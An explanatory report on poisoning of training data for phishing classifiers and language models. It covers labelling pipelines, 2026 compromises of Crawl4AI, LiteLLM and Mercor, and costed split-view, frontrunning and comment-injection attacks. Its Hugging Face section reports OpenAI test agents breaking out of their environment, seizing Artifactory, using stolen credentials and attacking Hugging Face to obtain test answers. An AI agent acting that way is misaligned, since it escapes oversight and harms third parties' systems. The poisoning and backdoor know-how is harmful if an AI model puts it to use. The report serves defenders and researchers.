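# Compromised web scrapers and mislabelled phishing data: how poisoning enters language model training and how it is found

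## How web pages become labelled training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Language models, which learn to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text, are vulnerable to it, as are classifiers, which sort input into categories. For example, a classifier may sort web pages into "phishing" and "benign" (harmless). Phishing is the impersonation of a trusted party, by message or web page, to obtain credentials or money. Software that blocks phishing depends heavily on classifiers.

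Both sorts of model take much of their training data from the web, more than anyone could read. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) contrast this practice with ordinary computer security, which tries to keep outsiders away from a system. Dataset builders let outsiders in by collecting material from anonymous, unverified sources.

A collection pipeline includes every step between the live web and the finished training set: fetching, extraction, labelling, filtering and storage. A scraper is a program that fetches pages and extracts data from them. "Crawler" is a narrower term for a program that follows links to find pages.

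### One phishing page, from report to training set

PhishTank's *FAQ* describes the service as a free community site, run by the security group Cisco Talos, where people report suspected phishing addresses, such as an emailed link to a fake bank sign-in page. Registered users examine the page and vote on whether it is phishing. The number of votes needed depends on the voters' past record, but one is never enough. The site then adds the verified address to a file that it updates every hour. According to PhishTank's *Developer Information*, each entry gives an identification number, the address, the times of report and verification, and the impersonated company if someone has identified it. The entry does not include a copy of the page.

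A scraper has to fetch phishing pages quickly, because hosting companies and site owners take them down. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) used a feed that supplies only addresses and ran its scraper every minute, but 33.36% of the phishing sites were unreachable because of server shutdowns or network errors. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), Dalton, Pargi and colleagues fetch each page within minutes of the report. They use full Chrome browsers, because many pages assemble their content with scripts that a simple scraper does not run, and they vary the network addresses from which the browsers connect.

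The varied addresses are a response to cloaking, which means serving a harmless page to visitors that look like automated scanners. Cloaking does more damage than a failed fetch, which only leaves a gap, because the fetch appears to succeed and the scraper stores the harmless page with the feed's "phishing" label. *PhishLumos* (2025) reports that cloaking or access errors blocked direct retrieval of the content at 77.0% of the addresses it took from Japan's computer emergency response team. That is far above 33%, but the lower figure counts only sites that did not load, and the two studies used different addresses.

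After the scraper fetches a page, an extraction program strips menus and page code and keeps the main text. Builders of phishing classifiers often keep the raw HTML as well, because forms and scripts can be evidence of phishing. Another program attaches the label, the judgement the model will learn to reproduce. Filters then remove duplicates and failed fetches. For example, Dalton and colleagues delete pages whose titles contain words such as "forbidden" or "not found", and then a person inspects samples of the rest.

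Dalton and colleagues tested the same cleaning procedure on two older datasets, and it rejected 65.5% of the phishing records in one and 43.8% in the other. In the first, 12,715 of 27,280 phishing records failed on their titles alone, mostly because they were error pages stored as phishing. Dalton and colleagues report a rejection rate below 1% for their own data, but they had already cleaned that data by the same rules, so the comparison is somewhat tilted in its favour.

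The surviving records go into storage. The builders set aside the most recent ones for testing. The training program reads the rest in batches and adjusts the model until its output matches the labels.

### What a record holds and which program writes it

A record is one stored item: the content, its source address, the time of capture and, where there is one, a label. Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, give an unusually full account of who writes what. Their system sends each address to eight specialised fetching programs and joins the results under a shared scan identifier. A record for a phishing classifier, in this system and similar ones, typically looks like this:

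| Field | What it holds | What writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The reported URL, usually in a tidied form too | The report feed, then a normalising program |
| Report details | Time of report, impersonated brand | The report feed |
| Identifier | A code that ties the parts together | The system that dispatches the fetchers |
| Capture | Time, HTML, screenshot, redirects | The scraper, driving a real browser |
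| Site background | Domain registration, security certificate, network records | A separate fetcher for each |
| Text and language | Main text without page code, detected language | The extraction and language-identification programs |
| Hash | A short fingerprint computed from the content, which changes if the content changes | The storage or deduplication program |
| Label | "Phishing" or "benign" | An import program, usually copying the verdict of the source |

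Labels are easy to get wrong across a whole dataset at once. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) merged two public datasets that both store legitimate pages as one and phishing as zero, the reverse of the usual convention, so it had to invert every label. Forgetting that one line of code would have trained the model to classify phishing pages as legitimate and legitimate pages as phishing. Where both datasets listed the same address, the merging program kept the entry from the larger and newer one.

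Changing a page's label from "phishing" to "benign" leaves the rest of the record unchanged, including the address, the capture time and the hash of the page. Whoever controls the import program, whether its owner or an intruder, therefore controls what the model learns about a page without altering the page itself.

### Where labels come from

A web page is usually labelled as phishing because its address appeared in a phishing feed. Of the 33,387 phishing scans that Çolhak and colleagues collected, 30,878 came from OpenPhish. This commercial service automatically finds and vets phishing addresses, without human validation, and publishes them within five minutes. It lists building machine-learning models as a use of its data. A classifier trained on such a feed learns to reproduce another program's classifications, including its mistakes.

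User reports fail differently. *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (2008) examined 176,654 PhishTank submissions that voters had decided, and found that they had rejected 5,295 (3%) as not phishing. Most of these looked like honest mistakes. Typically, someone had reported a small bank or credit union that used a separate domain for its online banking, which looks suspicious to a stranger. The figures are old, but people could easily make the same mistake today.

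Expert annotators are scarce. In the procedure of Dalton and colleagues, a program groups similar pages, a person decides whether to keep one representative of each group, and the program applies that decision to the page's nearest neighbours. The person typically has one to three hours for the whole dataset. This is a sensible use of their time, but one decision can determine whether many pages are kept without anyone having looked at them.

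"Benign" is the weaker of the two labels because it rests mostly on an absence of evidence of harm. Çolhak and colleagues sampled from a list of ten million ranked domains and kept the pages for which neither Google's threat-lookup service nor their own scanning platform returned a warning. They call the result a curated reference class and say that inclusion does not prove a page harmless. Dalton and colleagues took benign addresses from the browsing records of more than six million users of a security product and from search results for heavily impersonated brands. Nobody confirmed page by page that the sites in either dataset were safe.

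### What "mislabelled" means for a language model

The general text that a language model first learns from, in pretraining, has no separate labels. Each record in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, contains the extracted text, a hash of it, the addresses that served it, and when and how often the pages were captured. During pretraining the model learns to predict each next fragment of the text, so the text itself is the target. Such text can therefore be "mislabelled" only in the sense that it says something false, such as a forum post that gives a fake address as a bank's official sign-in page.

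The filters at this stage remove most documents but do little to check whether the content is true. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Address blocklists and simple heuristics cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates and repeated filler text left 9.7 billion. The usual quality rules check length, symbols and the presence of common words, which *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) classes as tests of surface quality. *CORTEX* (2026) compares several web corpora and lists two well-known ones, DCLM and C4, as having no assessment of factual accuracy.

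Blocklists can remove phishing pages. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects any page whose domain is on a public blocklist, a step that removed about 0.26% of the text. This kind of filter checks only where a page came from, not what it claims.

Later training stages bring judgements back in. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, treat pretraining, fine-tuning and preference alignment as separate openings for an attacker, and a wrong label takes a different form in each kind of data:

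- Instruction data pairs a request with the answer that the model should learn to give. The answer does the job of a label, and a bad pair shows a user asking about a phishing email and an assistant replying that it is safe.
- Preference data records which of two answers is better. A bad judgement ranks the reassuring answer above the warning.
- Guard-model data trains a model to judge whether content or a request is harmful. It resembles phishing-classifier data, an item plus a verdict, and a bad record marks a request to write a phishing email as harmless.

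### The basic forms of poisoning

A label flip changes only the label. For example, a fake bank page stays as the scraper found it, but its record is now marked "benign".

In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker alters the content but the label remains correct. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early attack on a spam filter, in which attackers filled spam with words from legitimate email so that the filter would begin to block legitimate email. The phishing equivalent would be correctly labelled phishing messages filled with the vocabulary of a company's real invoices.

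A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. A phishing filter with a backdoor catches fake bank pages as well as a normal filter does, except that it passes any page containing one particular phrase.

The terms "label flip" and "backdoor" overlap because the first refers to what the attacker changes and the second to what the model learns. Zhao and colleagues note that most backdoor attacks change both content and labels, but they cite one that changes only the labels.

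Cloaking is meant to hide a page from scanners, so the mislabelled records it produces are usually a side effect, although Dalton and colleagues warn that training on them can still poison a model. In these records, harmless content is labelled "phishing". The attack that most worries operators of phishing filters aims for the opposite error, in which phishing content is labelled "benign".

### Why a false "benign" usually costs more

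When a filter passes a phishing page, the user may type a password into it, which can lead to fraud, identity theft or a wider breach. Dalton and colleagues cite an estimated $16.6 billion in cyberfraud losses reported to the FBI for 2024. They say phishing contributed significantly but don't give its share. A false alarm blocks a legitimate page, which is a nuisance, but the blocked user knows about it and the site's owner soon does too. Once OpenPhish confirms a false alarm, it removes the address from its products and publishes the correction, whereas correcting a phishing page marked "benign" doesn't recover money a user has already lost to it.

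Some false alarms do serious harm too. PhishTank calls them "very damaging", and Dalton and colleagues say users are highly sensitive to them, which is why commercial filters aim to be right nearly every time they block. False alarms also outnumber missed phishing pages. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* puts phishing at roughly 1% of real inbound traffic. At that rate, the best model Dalton and colleagues tried on deliberately hard test sets was right in about 54% of its blocks when set to catch 90% of phishing. Out of 10,000 pages, it would miss 10 phishing pages and block about 76 legitimate ones. The missed pages therefore do more harm in total only if each does more harm than about eight false alarms. A stolen bank login probably does more harm than eight one-hour delays in reaching an online shop, but it might not do more harm than eight blocks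 of a hospital's patient portal.

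## How scrapers and data-processing systems are compromised

To change training labels, an intruder needs write access to a place where the collection pipeline creates or stores them. They can get some of this access through the scraper's server, the pipeline's third-party software, the machines that process datasets from outsiders, the storage system, or the network proxies. An attacker can also poison data without breaking in, by buying an expired domain or planting comments on a popular page, but this changes only the content of those pages.

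| Entry point | What an intruder can read | What an intruder can change |
|---|---|---|
| Scraper's server | Fetched pages, saved logins, access keys on the server | Records that the scraper produces from then on, and their labels if the same server assigns them |
| Software dependency | Whatever the program that loads it can read, often including passwords and keys | Whatever that program can write |
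| Worker that processes submitted datasets | Datasets passing through it, the worker's own keys | The worker's output; the original datasets only with further access |
| Storage credentials | Every record that the credentials cover | Any of those records, old or new, including labels, if the credentials permit writing |
| Proxy on the network path | The sites that the scraper visits, and sometimes the pages | Pages on their way to the scraper, or software on its way to a machine, if no later check catches the change |

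All five were named in security advisories or involved in break-ins in 2026. Published accounts of the break-ins show that intruders ran commands and stole data. None of the advisories, company reports or news articles on these cases describes a changed training label.

### A flaw in the scraper's own service

Crawl4AI is a free program that fetches web pages and turns them into clean text for language models. Its project page advertises it for AI agents, data pipelines and systems that look up documents while answering, so collecting training data is only one of its uses. People can run it inside their own program or as a server that returns pages requested over a network, and the serious flaws of 2026 were in the server.

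OSV's *CVE-2026-26216* (2026), an entry published on 12 February in a public database of software flaws, gives the first of them a severity of 10.0, the highest possible score. Before version 0.8.0, the server ran code contained in requests without checking who had sent them. An outsider could therefore run commands on the server, read and write its files, and move on to other machines on the internal network.

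On 6 July, OSV's *CVE-2026-57572* (2026) described another flaw with the same score, this time involving the options that the server passed to its web browser. A single request could run commands. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw, so an operator who had moved to 0.8.0 in response to the February advisory was still exposed.

Two more advisories came out in June. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-319* (2026) covers a flaw rated 9.8 that also let outsiders run commands, read and write files and take secrets, until version 0.8.7 fixed it. GitLab's *GHSA-f989-c77f-r2cq* (2026) covers a narrower flaw, which let a request send the server's secrets, such as its keys for language-model services, to an outsider. To change any data, an intruder would then have to use a stolen key somewhere else.

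These flaws were so dangerous largely because the server did not require a login by default. According to the Crawl4AI release notes, version 0.9.0 turned authentication on by default.

A severity score measures what a flaw permits once someone can reach it, not how many servers outsiders can reach or how often those servers are attacked. An operator who kept Crawl4AI on a private network faced much less risk, and OSV lists restricting network access as one of the workarounds for the 9.8 flaw. The four advisories show that an outsider could have written false records, but none reports an attack on a real operator.

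Whether an intruder can change labels would depend on how the operator had divided up the work. If a separate import program copies the labels from a feed, an intruder confined to the scraper's server can't flip them. The intruder can still replace the captured page, and putting phishing content into a record labelled "benign" teaches the classifier the same error as flipping the label. If another program computes the page's hash afterwards, the hash will match the replacement.

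The scraper Crawl4AI can pass each page to a language model and store the answer in fields that the operator defines. If an operator used this feature to classify pages, the same server would save both the page and its label, so an intruder on that server could change either.

### A malicious software dependency

A dependency is someone else's software that a program loads in order to work. It runs with the program's permissions, so a malicious dependency can read and write whatever the program can. The attacker does not have to know that the scraper exists, because the operator installs the malicious code during a routine update.

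LiteLLM is a widely used library that connects programs to the AI services of many companies. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on 24 March on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that open remote servers, then sent what it found to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

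Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to Trivy, a tool developers use to look for security flaws. The attackers had tampered with Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM's build system then downloaded it without specifying a version, and the tampered copy sent the attackers the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* list a shared build environment as a contributing cause. Because the attackers uploaded straight to PyPI, LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, and reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

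Crawl4AI was one of the programs that loaded LiteLLM. Its release notes describe version 0.8.6 as a security hotfix that replaced LiteLLM with unclecode-litellm because of the compromise, and they urge anyone on an earlier version to upgrade immediately. DepScope's package index entry, *unclecode-litellm*, describes the replacement as a "Pre-compromise fork of litellm", a separate copy of the code as it stood before the attack. The copy is version 1.81.13. LiteLLM's later audit found its own release of that number clean but did not cover the copy.

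The project's notes confirm that Crawl4AI depended on LiteLLM and that its maintainers treated the compromise as a danger to their users. They don't show that any Crawl4AI installation loaded the malicious code. That could have happened only if someone installed or upgraded during the short period when the malicious versions were available, on a system that accepted the newest LiteLLM.

Forty minutes was long enough to affect many organisations. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce.

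LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October. This time, as LiteLLM acknowledges, its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the company's analysis of the cause. On 27 May, someone put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform in a public code repository. The team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to take a token with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker later obtained two engineers' tokens, and used one to trigger the release and the other to approve it.

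The October version stayed on PyPI for less than two hours, and the cloud security firm Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000. This version stole credentials and loaded tools for running further commands, which would let an attacker change files directly. Like version 1.82.8 in March, it ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, so a scraper that never loaded LiteLLM could have run the malicious code because another program in the same environment needed the library.

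The attackers' known behaviour suggests that they wanted money. The Vanguard USA reports that within about four and a half hours they were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. Wiz associates this kind of testing with criminals who run AI services at a victim's expense.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, the best-known victim of the March attack, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The experts' answers and judgements serve as labels, so an intruder with write access to them would be very well placed to poison a language model.

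Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data.

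The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. The four-terabyte figure is better read as a claim, because although the article presents it as Mercor's own finding, the breakdown it gives comes from court filings and the hackers. The article also says the breach may have exposed the AI companies' labelling protocols and criteria for selecting data.

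These two articles describe only the copying of data, and neither reports that anyone altered an answer or a judgement in Mercor's data. The labelling protocols may also have been copied, which matters for poisoning because they would show an outsider what an approved record looks like.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang that profits from publicity, boasted only of theft. This is little reassurance that no data was poisoned, because a poisoner would benefit from staying silent. Other groups may also have had access, since Nolan cites a report that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, planned to work with several ransomware and extortion groups.

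### A worker that opens submitted datasets

A site that hosts datasets has to open files from strangers, for example to show visitors the first few rows. The program that opens these files is often called a worker. If it has a flaw, an attacker can submit a dataset that makes it leak secrets or run commands.

In July, AI agents used this route to attack Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

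Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents had attacked it, traced the break-in to a malicious dataset. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the fuller technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. One flaw in the dataset-processing software let the agents read files on the worker, including its secrets and source code. Another let them run commands there. The first flaw did not by itself let them change anything, but the second gave them access from which they moved into other internal systems.

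OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and gained full control of at least one server. They obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and reached administrator-level control over one cluster of servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists a single shared credential with full administrative rights among the findings, which helps to explain how access to one worker could lead to such wide access.

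The confirmed effect on customers' data was much smaller than this access would have allowed. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages were affected. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries.

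To copy answers, the agents only needed to read the five datasets. They also created their own datasets to attack the workers and to pass messages out, which shows that they could publish on Hugging Face but not that they changed anyone else's data. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had issued every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This suggests some caution, although the evidence concerns cloud commands, not edits to datasets.

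The agents also had a simpler way to alter datasets. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents. Someone with such a credential might be able to edit its owner's datasets without exploiting any flaw, and anyone who later downloaded those datasets would receive the altered versions.

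### Stolen storage credentials

An attacker whose storage credentials permit writing can change the finished records without compromising the scraper, the feed or the labelling program. This is the most direct way to flip a label, and it works as easily on old records as on new ones. The storage system may log the change, but under the name of a program that has permission to make it.

An intruder with read-only credentials can copy data but not change it, so it matters which kind was stolen. The 2026 reports describe the thefts much more clearly than the permissions the stolen credentials carried. The malicious LiteLLM versions collected whatever cloud credentials and database passwords they found, which would have differed between victims. According to OpenAI, an agent recovered a pair of cloud-storage credentials at Hugging Face, reported that they were valid and identified the storage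 area they belonged to. That establishes access to the storage, but the credentials may have been read-only.

Stolen credentials can also keep working after the malicious package is removed, so LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised and replace it. LiteLLM's own leaked master key still worked on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. An operator who installed the March version should therefore look for records altered at any time between the theft and the replacement of the last stolen key, not only on 24 March.

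### A proxy on the network path

A proxy relays traffic between machines. Builders of phishing datasets may use proxies to vary their scrapers' network addresses, and companies use them to control what their internal machines can reach.

An intruder on a scraper's proxy can see which sites the scraper visits. Encryption normally prevents the proxy from reading or changing the pages, but not if the operator has set the scraper to trust the proxy's own security certificate or to ignore certificate errors. The intruder could then replace a page before the scraper received it. The record would look normal, with the right address and capture time and a hash that matched the false page. The intruder could change the page's label only if the feed that supplies it came through the same proxy.

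The documented case from 2026 involved software packages, not web pages. OpenAI's test machines installed packages through Artifactory, which stores copies of them so the machines don't have to contact the public internet. According to OpenAI, agents took administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June through a previously unknown flaw. They installed add-ons that let them run commands and kept that access until OpenAI took the system offline on 5 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and within days agents used another unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet and then Hugging Face.

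OpenAI describes the agents using Artifactory to run commands, exchange messages and credentials, and get out of the test environment. An administrator of such a system might also be able to replace a package with a malicious one, which would give every machine that installed it a malicious dependency, but OpenAI does not describe the agents doing this.

### Why "no evidence of tampering" is weaker than proof

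In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted applications, and that its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger, because Hugging Face said it had confirmed that the software was clean, but said only that it had found no sign of tampering with the datasets.

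After the March attack, LiteLLM ran such a check on 20 earlier releases. It downloaded them from PyPI, scanned them for known signs of the malicious code and compared their contents with the corresponding source code. A match is strong evidence that nobody altered the release after LiteLLM built it, provided that the source code is a trusted copy the intruder could not have changed.

A search that finds nothing is only as good as its chance of finding something. Call the chance of tampering before the investigation *p*, and the chance that the investigation would detect real tampering *d*. If it raises no false alarms, then after it finds nothing the remaining chance of tampering is:

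*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose that *p* is 10%. If an investigation that would catch tampering nine times in ten finds none, the chance of tampering falls to about 1%. If the investigation would catch it only one time in five, the chance falls to about 8%, which is hardly any reassurance. A press release would report both results in the same words.

Several details of the 2026 cases make it hard to assume a high value for *d*:

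- In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used a stolen account to delete workflow records, which Help Net Security says limited the logs available to investigators.
- Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions that it was "able to recover". Part of the evidence came from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and the investigators could decipher most of the encrypted material but not all of it.
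- OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents on 27 June. Staff linked the activity to a cyber test and advised that it did not need to stop, so the evidence existed for some time before anyone understood its importance.

Early accounts also change. On 16 July Hugging Face was assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data, and by 27 July it had identified the five datasets. LiteLLM first suspected that its October attacker had used a recently patched flaw, but two days later it blamed the leaked key in a published analysis. These revisions are normal in an honest investigation, but they are a reason not to treat the first notice as final. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding that no unauthorised package shipped does not rule out write access.

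Changed labels would be especially hard to notice. A stolen database may turn up for sale, and malicious software may contact a suspicious domain, but a record changed from "phishing" to "benign" is still a valid record. Phishing datasets also contain many honest mistakes, so a few hundred deliberate ones might not stand out.

Still, probably nobody changed training labels in these incidents. Hugging Face recovered an unusually detailed log, and the intruders there were looking for test answers. The LiteLLM attackers wanted credentials to use or sell. But this argument rests mostly on what the intruders wanted, and some of them had enough access to try altering data.

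The operator of a phishing-data pipeline would also struggle to check its records the way LiteLLM checked its releases. LiteLLM could compare each release with its source code, but phishing pages often disappear within hours. Unless someone has kept an independent copy, the stored record may be the only remaining evidence of what a page contained.

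## Attacking the web page, the scraper or the training run

An attacker can try to change what a model learns at three points. Without access to the collection pipeline, they can alter web pages and rely on an uncompromised scraper to collect them. With access to the pipeline, they can write the records directly. With access to the training run, they can change the training program or the model itself without altering any records. These attacks differ in the access they require, how reliably a change reaches the model, and the evidence they leave.

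### Changing the pages that an honest scraper collects

Many large datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content found there. A dataset of captioned images, for example, may contain only captions and image addresses, so users have to fetch the images with a scraper. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe an attack on such lists that they call split-view poisoning. The person who compiled the list saw one image at an address, but someone who later downloads the dataset receives a different one.

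The simplest way to do this is to buy a domain. Owners only lease domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new files at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues counted the expired domains in August 2022 and priced them in July 2023. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

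New datasets have the same weakness. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total. The builders took nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some of the domains expired in the meantime.

The attack works only on people who download the images after the attacker takes over a domain. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of the listed files on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed files. By this strict test, LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. The only domain whose owner and images had both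 changed belonged to a reseller, who was serving advertisements.

An outsider who buys a domain can replace its images but not their captions, which are fixed in the published list. The attacker can get around this by choosing domains whose images already have useful captions. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M. By replacing 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the dataset, they made the trained model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. They made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

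Phishing datasets also start from lists of addresses. If a legitimate site's domain expires, an attacker could buy it and put up a fake sign-in page. A scraper working from an old list of popular sites would then store that page as "benign", so the attacker would get a false label without editing any labels. Fetching pages soon after the list comes out, as Dalton and colleagues do with phishing reports, leaves much less time for this.

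Frontrunning, the other attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably disappear before anyone copied the article. But dataset builders generally use Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, and the program that makes them visits articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before the program reaches it, the snapshot keeps the false text even after an editor has corrected the live page.

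Carlini and colleagues estimate from past edits and snapshot times that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect edit limits and IP address bans would keep a real attacker well below these totals. But an attacker who only wanted to plant a false sign-in address for one bank might need just a few articles, and could try again at the next snapshot.

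Both attacks depend on knowing which pages a dataset will include. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who doesn't know this and uses automated tools to post comments on many ordinary websites. The idea comes from propaganda campaigns, but the comments are meant to influence a future language model rather than people.

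### How much planted text reaches the training set

Most planted comments never reach a model. Graf and colleagues therefore estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that planted content ends up in the final training set, as the product of three rates:

*P*(included) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured, if injectable) × *P*(not filtered, if captured)

A page is "injectable" if an attacker can place text on it. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

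Text is "captured" if it remains after a program extracts the main content from the page. Graf and colleagues tested this on stored pages, not live sites. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran a widely used extraction program, which kept 71.9% of the planted text.

"Not filtered" means that a page survives the cleaning that follows. Rules on length, repetition, blocked addresses and the like kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those as English, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the English pages. About 5.5% of the pages therefore passed all three steps.

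The whole calculation is then:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, but the measured rates support the lower figure.

The planted text had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from 5.5% significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it, and the attacker can do little to improve its chances.

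Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. The attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to poison that much, so this comparison makes the attack sound easier than it is. The number of pages needed to get *n* poisoned documents into the training data is a more useful measure. It equals *n*/*p*, where *p* is the inclusion probability.

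Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as their example because earlier experiments had planted a backdoor in language models with that many. With a 0.13% chance of success per page, the attacker has to try about 192,000 pages, or about 186,000 if the probability is not rounded first. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times, which automated tools can do.

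The real number could be higher. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted them without an account. If the attacker used only such pages, and they were otherwise typical, the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues also looked for comment sections in stored page code, which does not show every defence against automated posting. The number could also be lower, because their filtering rate comes from a single set of filters, and an AI company with looser filters would let more through.

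Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, 65.3% of false claims that one company was better than another survived. A backdoor trigger, which has to stay exactly as the attacker wrote it, survived in only 6.7% of documents. If these rates applied to the earlier example, an attacker would need roughly 290,000 pages to get 250 documents containing the false claim through, but 2.9 million to get the same number through with the trigger intact.

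Text that a stranger places on a web page does not always reach a dataset. An attacker could pay for advertisements on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because the archive stores pages before their scripts load the advertisements. They then opened 10,000 pages in a full browser. About three quarters of the slots held advertisements in separate frames that text extraction does not read, and none of the readable text in the other slots came from an advertiser.

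### What control of the scraper adds

An intruder in the collection pipeline avoids some or all of these losses. The table shows how many attempts it would take to get the same 250 documents into the training data from different points in the pipeline.

| Where the attacker writes | What can still remove the text | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on web pages | Lack of a comment section, extraction, filters | About 192,000 pages |
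| Records, after extraction | Filters | About 4,500 records |
| Records, after filtering | Nothing before the training set | 250 records |

The middle figure is only illustrative. It assumes that 5.5% of the intruder's records survive filtering, a rate Graf and colleagues measured on web pages with comments, where the attacker had written only a small part of the text. The rate might be much higher for an intruder who writes whole records, or lower if the records resembled one another and the builder's program removed them as duplicates.

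The last figure holds only if the builder trains on every record that passes the filters and the records are not rewritten afterwards. If the builder trains on a random tenth of those records, the intruder needs about 2,500. Rewriting would destroy most triggers, whether they arrived in a comment or in a forged record.

For a phishing classifier, control of labels matters more than these numbers. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who compile, store and download a dataset are honest, so their attacker can't change a caption or add an address to the list. Someone who has compromised the scraper or the program that imports labels is not limited in this way. Carlini and colleagues warn that a compromised maintainer could distribute false labels, which their attacks from outside cannot do.

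NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, treats control over labels as a basic distinction between attackers. An attacker under a "label limit" can change training examples but not their labels, and so has to use clean-label poisoning. This limit is normal when someone else does the labelling. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can submit files to a public scanning service, but antivirus programs classify them as malicious or harmless.

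Clean-label attacks often require careful work. Many of the methods NIST lists use mathematical optimisation to find small changes that will mislead the model, and researchers have tested most of the targeted ones only on images. According to NIST, an attacker who controls the labels can simply insert several examples with the label they want the model to learn. An intruder in a phishing pipeline could do this by flipping labels, without knowing anything about the model.

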